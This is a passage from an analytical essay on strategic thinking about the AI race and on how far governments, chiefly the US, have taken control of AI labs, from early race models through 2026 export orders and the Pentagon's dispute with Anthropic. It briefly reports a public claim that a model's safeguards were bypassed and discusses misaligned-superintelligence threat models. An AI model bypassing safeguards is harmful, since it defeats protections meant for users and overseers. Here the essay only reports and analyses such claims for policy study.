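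American intelligence officials were interested too. Jason Matheny, who then ran IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funding body, commissioned a study from Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in July 2017 as *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Allen and Chan examined how the US government had managed nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber technology and biotechnology. They concluded that AI could transform national security as much as these had, by changing military, informational and economic power. They recommended that the government try to keep its technological lead, support peaceful and commercial uses, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. These aims can conflict, and a government must also decide how to deal with an industry it doesn't own.

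### War and diplomacy enter the theory

At first, scholars of international politics had written little about AI. Horowitz found many articles on AI in the popular press but much less systematic academic work on what it meant for national security. Zwetsloot's *Syllabus: Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), a reading list that grew out of a two-week workshop at Yale, lists only three papers on the idea of an AI race. One is the 2013 model of rival teams, and Zwetsloot thought none of the three covered the idea in much depth.

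Zwetsloot filled the gap with research on older weapons, most of which never mentions AI. It covers how states bargain, check that rivals are keeping agreements and deter attacks, and whether a technology favours attackers or defenders. Teams in the 2013 model cannot bargain, check agreements or deter attacks. The list also includes work on preventive attack, such as a history of American debates in the early 1960s about whether to stop China's nuclear programme by force. Zwetsloot thought a preventive strike over AI was probably a distant risk, but the idea returned in 2025 with MAIM, the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

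Zwetsloot also warned that the two sides in an AI race may have less reason to stop than those in an ordinary arms race, such as one over missiles. An ordinary arms race takes money from other things that people and governments want, while investment in AI can earn commercial returns.

In a 2017 talk, the political scientist Allan Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". A year later, his *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), which came from the Oxford institute that had produced the 2013 model, set out a research agenda for the field. He listed four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. One was misaligned superhuman AI, which is close to the disaster in the 2013 model. The others were totalitarian rule that nobody can overturn, war between great powers, and a gradual loss of values as everyone gives up what they care about to stay competitive. Totalitarian rule and great-power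 war depend directly on what states do, and they could happen even if the AI worked exactly as its makers intended.

Dafoe also explained why attention might keep moving towards governments. He thought economics was a good guide to competition over AI as long as AI gave no strategic military benefit. Once it did, he expected international security to dominate or at least heavily shape economic decisions, and states might try to control AI research and close it to outsiders. He asked what difference it would make if the leading team were a state, or had a state's close support, but did not answer.

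He also considered what could start a race, using the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration, which did not want a space race, tried to persuade the public that the satellite mattered little. But within months the United States had reorganised its technology policy and created the agency now called DARPA. A government may therefore have to join a race because its voters think there is one.

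In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), another of the three papers on Zwetsloot's list, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studied how talk of a race could do harm. They worried that such talk would leave less room for careful discussion of the technology, even if nobody was racing. It could also help start a real race, in which competitors would cut corners on safety and might come into conflict. If somebody won, power could become dangerously concentrated. They suggested that researchers describe AI as a shared project instead. Their argument also applied to strategists, because an analyst who warns that China is racing may give both countries a reason to race.

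### A commission, chips and ChatGPT

Washington accepted the idea of a national race much more readily than the warnings about it. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and in 2021 the commission reported that the country was not prepared enough to compete with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the commission called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

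After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, senior officials became more concerned about AGI. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in American policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Strategists had discussed all three for years. By the end of Biden's term, his senior advisers were telling Axios that every move was meant to keep China from reaching AGI first.

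The chip controls changed what strategists meant by a lead. In the 2013 model, a team's capability is a random number that no other team can affect. A government, however, can increase its lead by holding its rival back, and the rival may see this as a hostile act.

### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems more capable than people until the company dismissed him in the spring of 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that combined the older worry about an intelligence explosion with the newer one about China. In it, he uses a forecast about technology to support a recommendation about government.

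Aschenbrenner began by extrapolating the growth in computing power and the improvement in training methods. He found it strikingly plausible that by 2027 AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. Companies could then run huge numbers of these systems at once, which might compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He was putting a date on a process similar to one Shulman and Armstrong had described in 2011.

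Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's technology was decades ahead, and it won the ground war in about a hundred hours. Like Shulman and Armstrong, he also thought a lead in superintelligence might let a state disarm a nuclear rival.

Aschenbrenner did not think the American lead over China was safe. China could probably make enough usable chips of its own, and it built power stations much faster than the United States. It could also steal what it lacked. He complained that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought, though they held the methods for building AGI and would soon hold the weights of models that could do AI research. If Chinese spies stole such a model just before the intelligence explosion, China could start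 its own almost immediately. In his view, private companies could not keep out a major power's intelligence service without help from their government.

Partly for this reason, he expected the American government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he thought it should. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence and that nobody should want the head of a private company to have sole command of it. The labs might take part without being nationalized outright, either by working with the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon or by forming a joint venture with it and the large cloud computing companies. Transformer reports that he also called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply to beat China.

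Aschenbrenner cared a great deal about who would win. A dictator normally depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. With superintelligence he could replace them with machines and perhaps stay in power for ever. Democracies have courts, elections and a tradition of civilian control over the military, so Aschenbrenner thought they would be much safer owners of superintelligence. He wanted a coalition of democracies to get far enough ahead to offer China a share in the peaceful benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses.

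Aschenbrenner also believed that a large lead would make AI safer. If the United States were two years ahead, it could use some of that time to work on safety during the intelligence explosion, but with a lead of two months it would have too little time to pause. The 2013 model partly supports him. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum. Doubling the lead therefore doubles the leader's precautions until they reach that maximum, but if enmity also doubles, the leader is no more careful than before. Aschenbrenner told American readers that the survival of the free world was at stake, which would give anyone who believed him a reason to take more risks to win. His plan also requires the leader to give up some of its lead for safety, which a government afraid of losing may not want to do.

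Aschenbrenner's account of China is another weak point. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI, so in 2024 he did not think it had fully done so. An American crash programme might prompt it to. He could answer that Beijing would notice such a powerful technology anyway, and that by then it would be too late to build secure labs. The disagreement is about how much American actions and statements affect Chinese policy, which an American forecast of computing power cannot settle.

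### Did companies sell the race to Washington?

A rival explanation for the turn to governments is that companies promoted the idea of a race between nations because they profited from it. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If the report is right, the head of a leading lab was invoking competition with China at a time when people around the labs mostly worried about rival labs.

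Companies facing new rules have also cited competition with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition would cause American firms to fall behind Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, finds similar arguments against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for powerful models before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that the bill would let China take the lead.

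More recently, companies have used the same argument to seek investment and subsidies as well as freedom from rules, which AI Now calls the "AI arms race 2.0". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan and connected it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, argued that the Pentagon should spend more on AI and won large contracts from it.

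In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, Werner (2024) describes how the labs went from speaking mainly of benefits for all humanity around 2022 to presenting AI, two years later, as a contest with China in which the loser might never recover. She calls this securitization, a term from political science for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem legitimate. It works only if the audience accepts the claim. In her view, the labs wanted to win government support and prevent rules they disliked. She also saw that the audience included Chinese leaders as well as American officials. If Chinese leaders believed that the loser would be permanently subjugated, they would have good reason to speed up or to attack the supply of chips.

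All this is good evidence that companies used the national race, but weaker evidence that they created it. Governments had their own reasons, and some of their plans came before most of the lobbying. The Pentagon's interest in AI and the Obama administration's research plan both date from 2016 or earlier, and China recognised AI's importance without prompting from American firms. The chip controls are also hard to explain as a favour to industry, because they closed a huge market to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which called them misguided. AI Now itself says the new arms race brings both benefits and risks for such companies, and names Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as a vocal supporter of the thinking behind the policy.

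Anthropic wanted tighter controls while Nvidia wanted to sell, and each could say its preference would help America win. Companies drew opposite conclusions from the same race, and those conclusions usually suited their business, so it is reasonable to discount what they say about it. But having an interest does not prove that they are insincere. Werner thinks Altman's and Amodei's early writings show a deep conviction that the winner takes all, and she shares the belief that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after his essays appeared, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if people act on his forecast, but he may simply have bet on what he believed.

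Both explanations give too little weight to the strategists. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the chip controls to a small group of officials and researchers that included Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had worked on existential risk at the Oxford institute that produced the 2013 model, and later worked at the National Security Commission on AI. Zwetsloot's reading list includes Buchanan's book on the security dilemma in cyberspace. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded much of the research in this circle and had also given OpenAI $30 million. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

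Companies probably amplified talk of a national race and made it more useful to themselves, while officials and scholars supplied much of its content. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race talk in 2018, also co-wrote the forthcoming paper on which much of the Transformer article relies, so his warning and the article should not count as independent findings.

### Two races, or a wider world

Under President Trump the race continued, but its goal became less clear. His adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", defined victory as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. If victory means market share, selling chips to China may help America win, whereas the Biden administration thought such sales could make America lose. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the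 Washington think tank CNAS, had already compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon.

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI. Official plans could conceal a secret programme, but Beijing has also made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led AGI project would need. This is stronger evidence against such a project than the wording of the plans, though it might reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition.

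Ferguson compares the American labs to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no regulator can control, but he considers the race between the superpowers more dangerous. He expects that a détente between Washington and Beijing, based on AI arms control, would also calm the companies by reducing their need to behave like mafias. Those who blame the companies think the influence runs mainly the other way, from corporate lobbying to national rivalry. If they are right, a détente could fail because firms that profit from the race would work to revive it.

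Other scholars reject the idea that two countries will decide the outcome. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) reports on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. Turobov and his colleagues found these bodies converging on similar priorities, such as accountability for decisions made with AI, data protection and help for workers, even though there was reason to expect that rivalry between the United States and China would split them. Their methods differed. On transparency, for example, ASEAN requires that people know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms.

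Turobov does not deny that the superpowers compete, but he argues that Western governments overlook the influence that comes from hosting negotiations and writing the first rules, which ASEAN has gained without leading in technology. His evidence comes from official documents, which are a better record of these bodies' priorities for AI than of what they do. Those priorities mostly concern how people use AI, so the agreement he found could grow while two governments, or a few companies, keep racing towards superintelligence.

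## Before 2024, did strategists expect governments to take over AI projects?

Before 2024, several strategists expected governments to take over AI projects or direct them closely. Some predicted nationalization, in which a state takes ownership or command of a private project. Others expected a "soft" version, in which the state gets much of the same control through contracts, orders or a stake in the company.

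Essayists introduced government takeover of AI projects into the analysis. They thought its likelihood depended mainly on whether a government would notice a promising project in time and whether it could run one competently.

### The argument for takeover

Tomasik argued in 2013 that advanced AI would threaten national security, and that a powerful country's armed forces would have to be very naive to leave it in private hands indefinitely. He thought the American military would at some point confiscate the leading project, unless the military already had a more advanced one in secret. He conceded that the US government as a whole was slow and incompetent with computers, but he thought some agencies were at the cutting edge. He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as proof that the government could make breakthroughs when it really tried.

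These three examples show that a government can organise a major technical project. But the government started all three, so they provide little evidence of whether it would seize a project that a company had already built.

In a later version of the essay, Tomasik also relied on Altman's prediction that governments would have more resources than any company. The sums American companies now plan to invest make that prediction less certain than it seemed when AI labs were small.

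Tomasik listed three ways in which a private project might escape:

- AI might improve so suddenly that the project finished before anyone in government realised what was happening.
- The developers might stay hidden for long enough, though he thought this would become harder as surveillance improved.
- They might move to a safe-haven country whose government would leave them alone. He suspected that other countries would prevent this, much as they try to suppress terrorism abroad.

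A commenter on the LessWrong version of Tomasik's essay suggested a more mundane version of the first exception. Governments might overlook AI until it was too late because it was probably nobody's job to watch for it.

Bostrom likewise thought that a government might notice a large project and take it over. On this reasoning, the move to training AI in huge data centres should have made takeover more likely, since a company can hardly hide a data centre or move it abroad quickly. But a government that is able to take over a project still needs a reason to do so.

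### Who owned the projects?

These early forecasts relied on very little information about who was trying to build AGI. Baum (2017) made the first systematic attempt to find out in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, and identified 45 active projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched more widely for the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They found 25 more projects that had been active in 2017 and reclassified the original 45 under the new survey's rules.

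| Type of owner | The 45 projects found in 2017 | All 70 known to have been active in 2017 | The 72 active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| University or other academic institution | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Non-profit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The columns add up to slightly more than the number of projects because a few projects had two kinds of owner. In 2020 only two projects belonged solely to a government, in both cases the Chinese government. Nine had some connection with a military, mostly through funding for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from the public record that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They expected governments to matter more as regulators of private projects than as builders of their own.

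The counts give DeepMind and a hobbyist's project equal weight, although the largest projects had over a hundred times as many staff as the smallest. They also leave out most work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, because they include it only if its developers said they were trying to build AGI. The surveys used only public information, so they could have missed a secret military programme.

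Even so, they provide some evidence about Tomasik's exceptions. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence at the time, so developers could stay out of view, at least from researchers using search engines. Twenty of the projects active in 2020 worked in more than one country. Tomasik imagined developers fleeing abroad to escape their government, but it was already unclear which government would take over a project like DeepMind, a London lab that Google owned.

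### Earlier technologies

Whether someone expects a government takeover depends largely on which precedent they have in mind. After the Second World War, the United States placed nuclear weapons research under pervasive secrecy and control. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information relevant to making nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has seen it.

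In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), Leung chose different precedents: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. She called these strategic general purpose technologies, meaning they have many uses, could create great economic value and could substantially affect national security. Her model follows the state, firms and researchers through three phases, in which a technology first shows promise, then spreads commercially, and finally becomes an object of open conflict.

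According to the model, the three groups have good reasons to cooperate at first. The state needs firms for the most advanced technology, and both fund research. As the technology matures, the groups come into conflict because the state tries to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge, skilled people and products to its adversaries. Leung judged that the model fitted much of the history of her three cases.

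For AI, she predicted that firms would face more legal constraints and more pressure to serve national defence, and that some would willingly sell to the state. She also expected researchers to lose political influence, although protests by employees at AI companies seemed at the time to show the opposite. She therefore thought state control would probably grow, but through tools such as export controls. Her forecast differs from Tomasik's. The chip controls of 2022 fit hers well, because they limited what companies could sell without changing who owned them.

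The history of cryptography shows how limited such control can be. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American communications, warned publicly that academic papers on encryption were endangering the agency's work. The NSA had no legal power to review research that it did not fund, so it agreed with researchers on a voluntary system in which authors could submit papers for comment. The agency asked for few changes, and in 1989 a computer scientist distributed a paper on encryption despite its objections.

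### What the law allowed

Leung also co-wrote the most detailed study of these powers, *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021). *AI Policy Levers* ranked ten tools that the US government could use to shape AI for national security reasons, from most to least likely. Research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls ranked highest, and the government was already using all three. The Defense Production Act came eighth, and a "born secret" rule for AI, which many legal experts would consider unconstitutional, came last.

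Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 in response to the Korean War, modelling it on the emergency powers of the Second World War. It has to renew the Act every few years, and has gradually widened the meaning of "national defense" to include natural disasters, terrorism and other emergencies. The president usually delegates the powers to departments and agencies. Three parts of the Act matter most here:

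- Title I lets the government require a company to accept a contract and to fulfil it before its other orders.
- Title III lets the government expand the supply of critical goods with loans, loan guarantees and promises to buy. It can also install equipment in private factories.
- Title VII covers several separate powers. The government can block foreign takeovers that threaten national security, arrange voluntary agreements with industry, and keep a reserve of executives who are willing to serve in an emergency.

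If the government wanted computing power for its own AI project, it could use Title I to order a company to give the project priority in its data centres, and the company's commercial customers would have to wait. It could also make a chip designer put a specialised military chip ahead of other work. Both companies would still belong to their shareholders, but the government could speed up one project in the race and slow down others.

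Fischer and colleagues found it much harder to imagine how Titles I and III would apply to AI software and research, because the government mainly uses them to get more of something. A lab can copy a finished model as often as it likes. The government also could not use the reserve to draft top AI researchers, because membership is voluntary. The reserve was underfunded and poorly run even at the height of the Cold War.

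In October 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. The government began by requiring information, rather than the goods and people that the 2021 study had looked for ways to compel companies to supply.

None of these three titles allows a president to seize a company outright. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to seize an AI lab in peacetime would therefore probably need a new law, or a legal argument that the courts had not yet accepted.

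Other powers are narrower still. The government can order an inventor to keep the contents of a patent application secret, but this achieves little if researchers have already published the idea online. It can also bring antitrust cases against large companies, and the threat of one might persuade a company to cooperate, but courts and legal tradition limit the use of antitrust law for purposes unrelated to competition.

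Fischer and colleagues deliberately left out wartime powers and any new laws Congress might pass in a crisis. A takeover would most likely depend on those powers and laws, so the low ranking of the Defense Production Act is evidence about ordinary politics and not about what a government would do in a crisis.

### The case against takeover

The simplest objection is that a government could seize a lab and lose the people who made it valuable. One of Tomasik's readers guessed that many top software engineers would rather earn $150,000 at Google than $200,000 working for the government. Much can depend on even one person. The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues includes a project at Singapore's main defence research agency that apparently stopped when its leader left.

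Another reader doubted that governments could recognise talent even if they had the money to hire it, since governments do not earn their income by competing in a market. Tomasik replied that nobody would call the government a failure at building nuclear weapons. It might work less efficiently than a company, but it could forbid companies to compete with it. This power answers the objection for a race within one country, but a government cannot order a foreign rival to stop, so it could still fall behind another country if its best engineers resigned.

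Contracts can avoid both problems. A government can pay a lab for access to its models, leave the staff and management in place, and let investors carry much of the cost and risk. Tomasik himself accepted that the government might use private contractors. Companies have reason to agree because they depend on the government for permission to operate and for help in foreign markets.

Contracts work less well if the government and the company disagree about something important, such as whether to release a model or how long to test it. The government might then want the power to give orders. The objections therefore make soft nationalization look more likely than outright seizure, at least until a crisis, but companies might still lose control of the most important decisions.

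### How takeover would change a race

A forecaster who expects governments to take over AI projects will usually expect fewer racers. If the United States merged five labs into one national project and China did the same, a race among ten teams would become a race between two. In the 2013 model, fewer teams usually means less danger, but this benefit could disappear if officials disliked their foreign rival more than the labs had disliked each other. In an invented example, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50% risk of disaster as two teams with an enmity of 1, when no team knows anyone's capability and µ is 1.

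The merger might also never happen. A government could start its own project and leave the private ones running, which would add a competitor to the race. Tomasik also worried that private developers who saw governments becoming interested might hurry to finish before a takeover.

A government takeover would probably bring more secrecy. Of the 45 projects in the original survey, 25 had published at least some of their code, and in 2020 DeepMind and OpenAI were still working together on safety research. Classifying a project would make such cooperation harder, but it might also make the project harder to copy, which could slow the race. In the 2013 model, rivals who know less about each other often take fewer risks, but the model assumes that they never need to persuade each other that they are keeping an agreement.

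The effect on safety culture was much harder to predict. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, describes a survey in which experts disagreed about how likely a bad outcome would be if the first AGI came from the US military, a private company or an open-source project. In 2017, according to GCRI, the institute that published Baum's survey, one group of corporate projects was active on safety, while many military-funded projects were not. But most of those military-funded projects were academic, and academic projects in general did little on safety, so the military funding may not have been the cause.

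One of Tomasik's readers had a different concern, that an army, a spy agency or a finance ministry might build the first government AI to serve its own narrow purpose. A takeover could thus reduce competitive pressure but still leave the project with worse goals.

The strongest argument for preferring governments was Tomasik's view that two states could negotiate treaties, and respond to each other's behaviour over time, more easily than many private developers could. But a government can sign a treaty without owning the labs and then pass laws that bind its companies, provided it knows what they are doing and can enforce the rules.

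Government ownership doesn't solve the problem of cheating either. In *Singularity Rising*, which he quoted in reply to Tomasik, the economist James Miller imagined an American president who considers letting China monitor his AI programme in return for monitoring China's. The president decides against it because each country could set up a fake programme for the other to watch while continuing the real one in secret.

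## How much control have governments taken over AI companies since 2024?

No government has seized a leading AI lab since 2024, but the American government has barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, shut the company out of military supply chains and bought shares in the chipmaker Intel. Whether this is the takeover that Tomasik and Aschenbrenner expected depends on the kind of control one means. A state owns a company to the extent that it holds its shares. It commands a company when it can order it to build, release or withdraw a product. It influences a company when the company goes along with officials because it needs their money, permission or goodwill. A state can own part of a company and still have very little command over it. The American government holds 9.9% of Intel but has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote as the board does, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s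 Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026).

### One project or several?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. The commission wanted the US government to give long-term contracts and funding to private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so the plan relied more on money than on government ownership. Two years later, the government has announced no such programme.

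Soon afterwards Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The essay considers whether merging the labs would be wise, given the effects on racing, security and the distribution of power.

A merger would end the race among the Western labs, which could then stop skimping on tests to beat each other. But Beijing might find a national project much more threatening than several commercial labs, and speed up its own work. The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer sites to guard and could get more help from intelligence agencies, but it would be a more tempting target because a thief would find everything in one place.

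Hadshar and Davidson worried most that a merger would concentrate power. When there are several labs, customers can switch to another, unhappy employees can join a competitor, and no single group controls the only powerful model. The leaders of a merged project would face none of these limits, so Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed a merger. A supporter could reply that courts and Congress could supervise one project more easily than five. Whether that is true depends on how officials use their power over AI companies, which they began to do in 2026.

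### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading lab to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded permission to use Anthropic's model Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', and to treat Anthropic as a danger to its supply chain. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the military needs Claude and the second that keeping Claude is unsafe. The Pentagon carried out the second threat on 3 March 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". It gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products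 and forbade contractors to use them in defence work.

Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company under the first statute, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against it under the second. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter.

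Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning could apply to labs other than Anthropic, although the Pentagon would still have to claim that the refusals endangered national security. The ruling does not let officials rewrite Claude. The Pentagon can stop buying a product, as any customer can, but it can also keep thousands of other firms from using that product in their defence work.

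The government's treatment of one lab may influence the others. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the administration acted against Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats it as certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to sign.

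### Who decides when a model comes out?

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review of new models. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are powerful enough to qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out.

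Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use, on 9 June. The next day someone claimed on X to have bypassed the safeguards, and Amazon and other companies reportedly warned the department about such bypasses. National Law Review describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

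Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because they ran on a cloud service shared by people of many nationalities, and sorting them by nationality was impractical, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then, the order on foreign access had become a way to bargain over the models' safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

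OpenAI had planned to make its next model, GPT-5.6, openly available on 26 June. Instead it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In August officials reportedly completed the rules for the voluntary review, but they did not publish them.

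The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, and some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as a system of advance approval that was voluntary in name only. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the government intervening in one company after another without clear rules. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, wrote on 9 July that the June order stopped short of licensing.

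Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI had no legal duty to delay GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully create a compulsory licence without authority from Congress. Export law provides some authority, but it mainly concerns foreigners. The June directive cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. If a lab learned to separate them, the same order would harm it much less, and the government would have less leverage.

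The June directive lasted only 18 days, but it is still the clearest case since 2024 of the government commanding an American lab. It stopped the company from selling a finished model to some customers, but did not tell it what to build next. It also gave officials some power over which lab reached the market first. The Center for American Progress accepts that there may have been good reasons to act against Anthropic's models. It worries more that a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, perhaps because his family had invested in the first. Officials already had this much discretion while the labs were separate, which supports Hadshar and Davidson's worry about a merged project.

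### Promises, a task force and a telephone call

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and gives the government no power to punish a company that breaks it.

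Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of the force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against labs that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

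In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and represent the department in dealings with Clayton's group. Its main purposes are enforcement and protecting American technology.

The same month, the government also influenced a company's leadership without issuing a formal order. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia amid a federal criminal inquiry involving a large buyer of its hardware. Trump called into a board meeting to press for his return, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy had considered using the Defense Production Act as leverage. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* cites one person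 familiar with the talks, who reasoned that the Act does not let a president appoint a chief executive, but that the government could use it to shift Nvidia's production towards military projects and so reduce its profits.

Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports that a Pentagon official denied the conversations took place, and that a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened. The discussion of the Act is therefore disputed, but Trump has confirmed his own part. His government helped decide who would run Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, without owning a controlling stake in the company.

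The labs are asking for more binding rules. On 30 November, in the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei suggested that the law require audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence may become.

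David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can afford to comply with such rules and start-ups cannot. Advocates of AI safety reply that small models can also be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Amodei's plan would give the federal government more control over the pace of research than anything it did in June, but Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after his first essay.

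The midterm elections of November 2026 may change that. Wiblin, a podcast host, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster in the new Senate. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects those votes to be hard to get unless lawmakers weaken the bill or public concern grows. He thinks narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, have a better chance.

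### Should the public own the labs?

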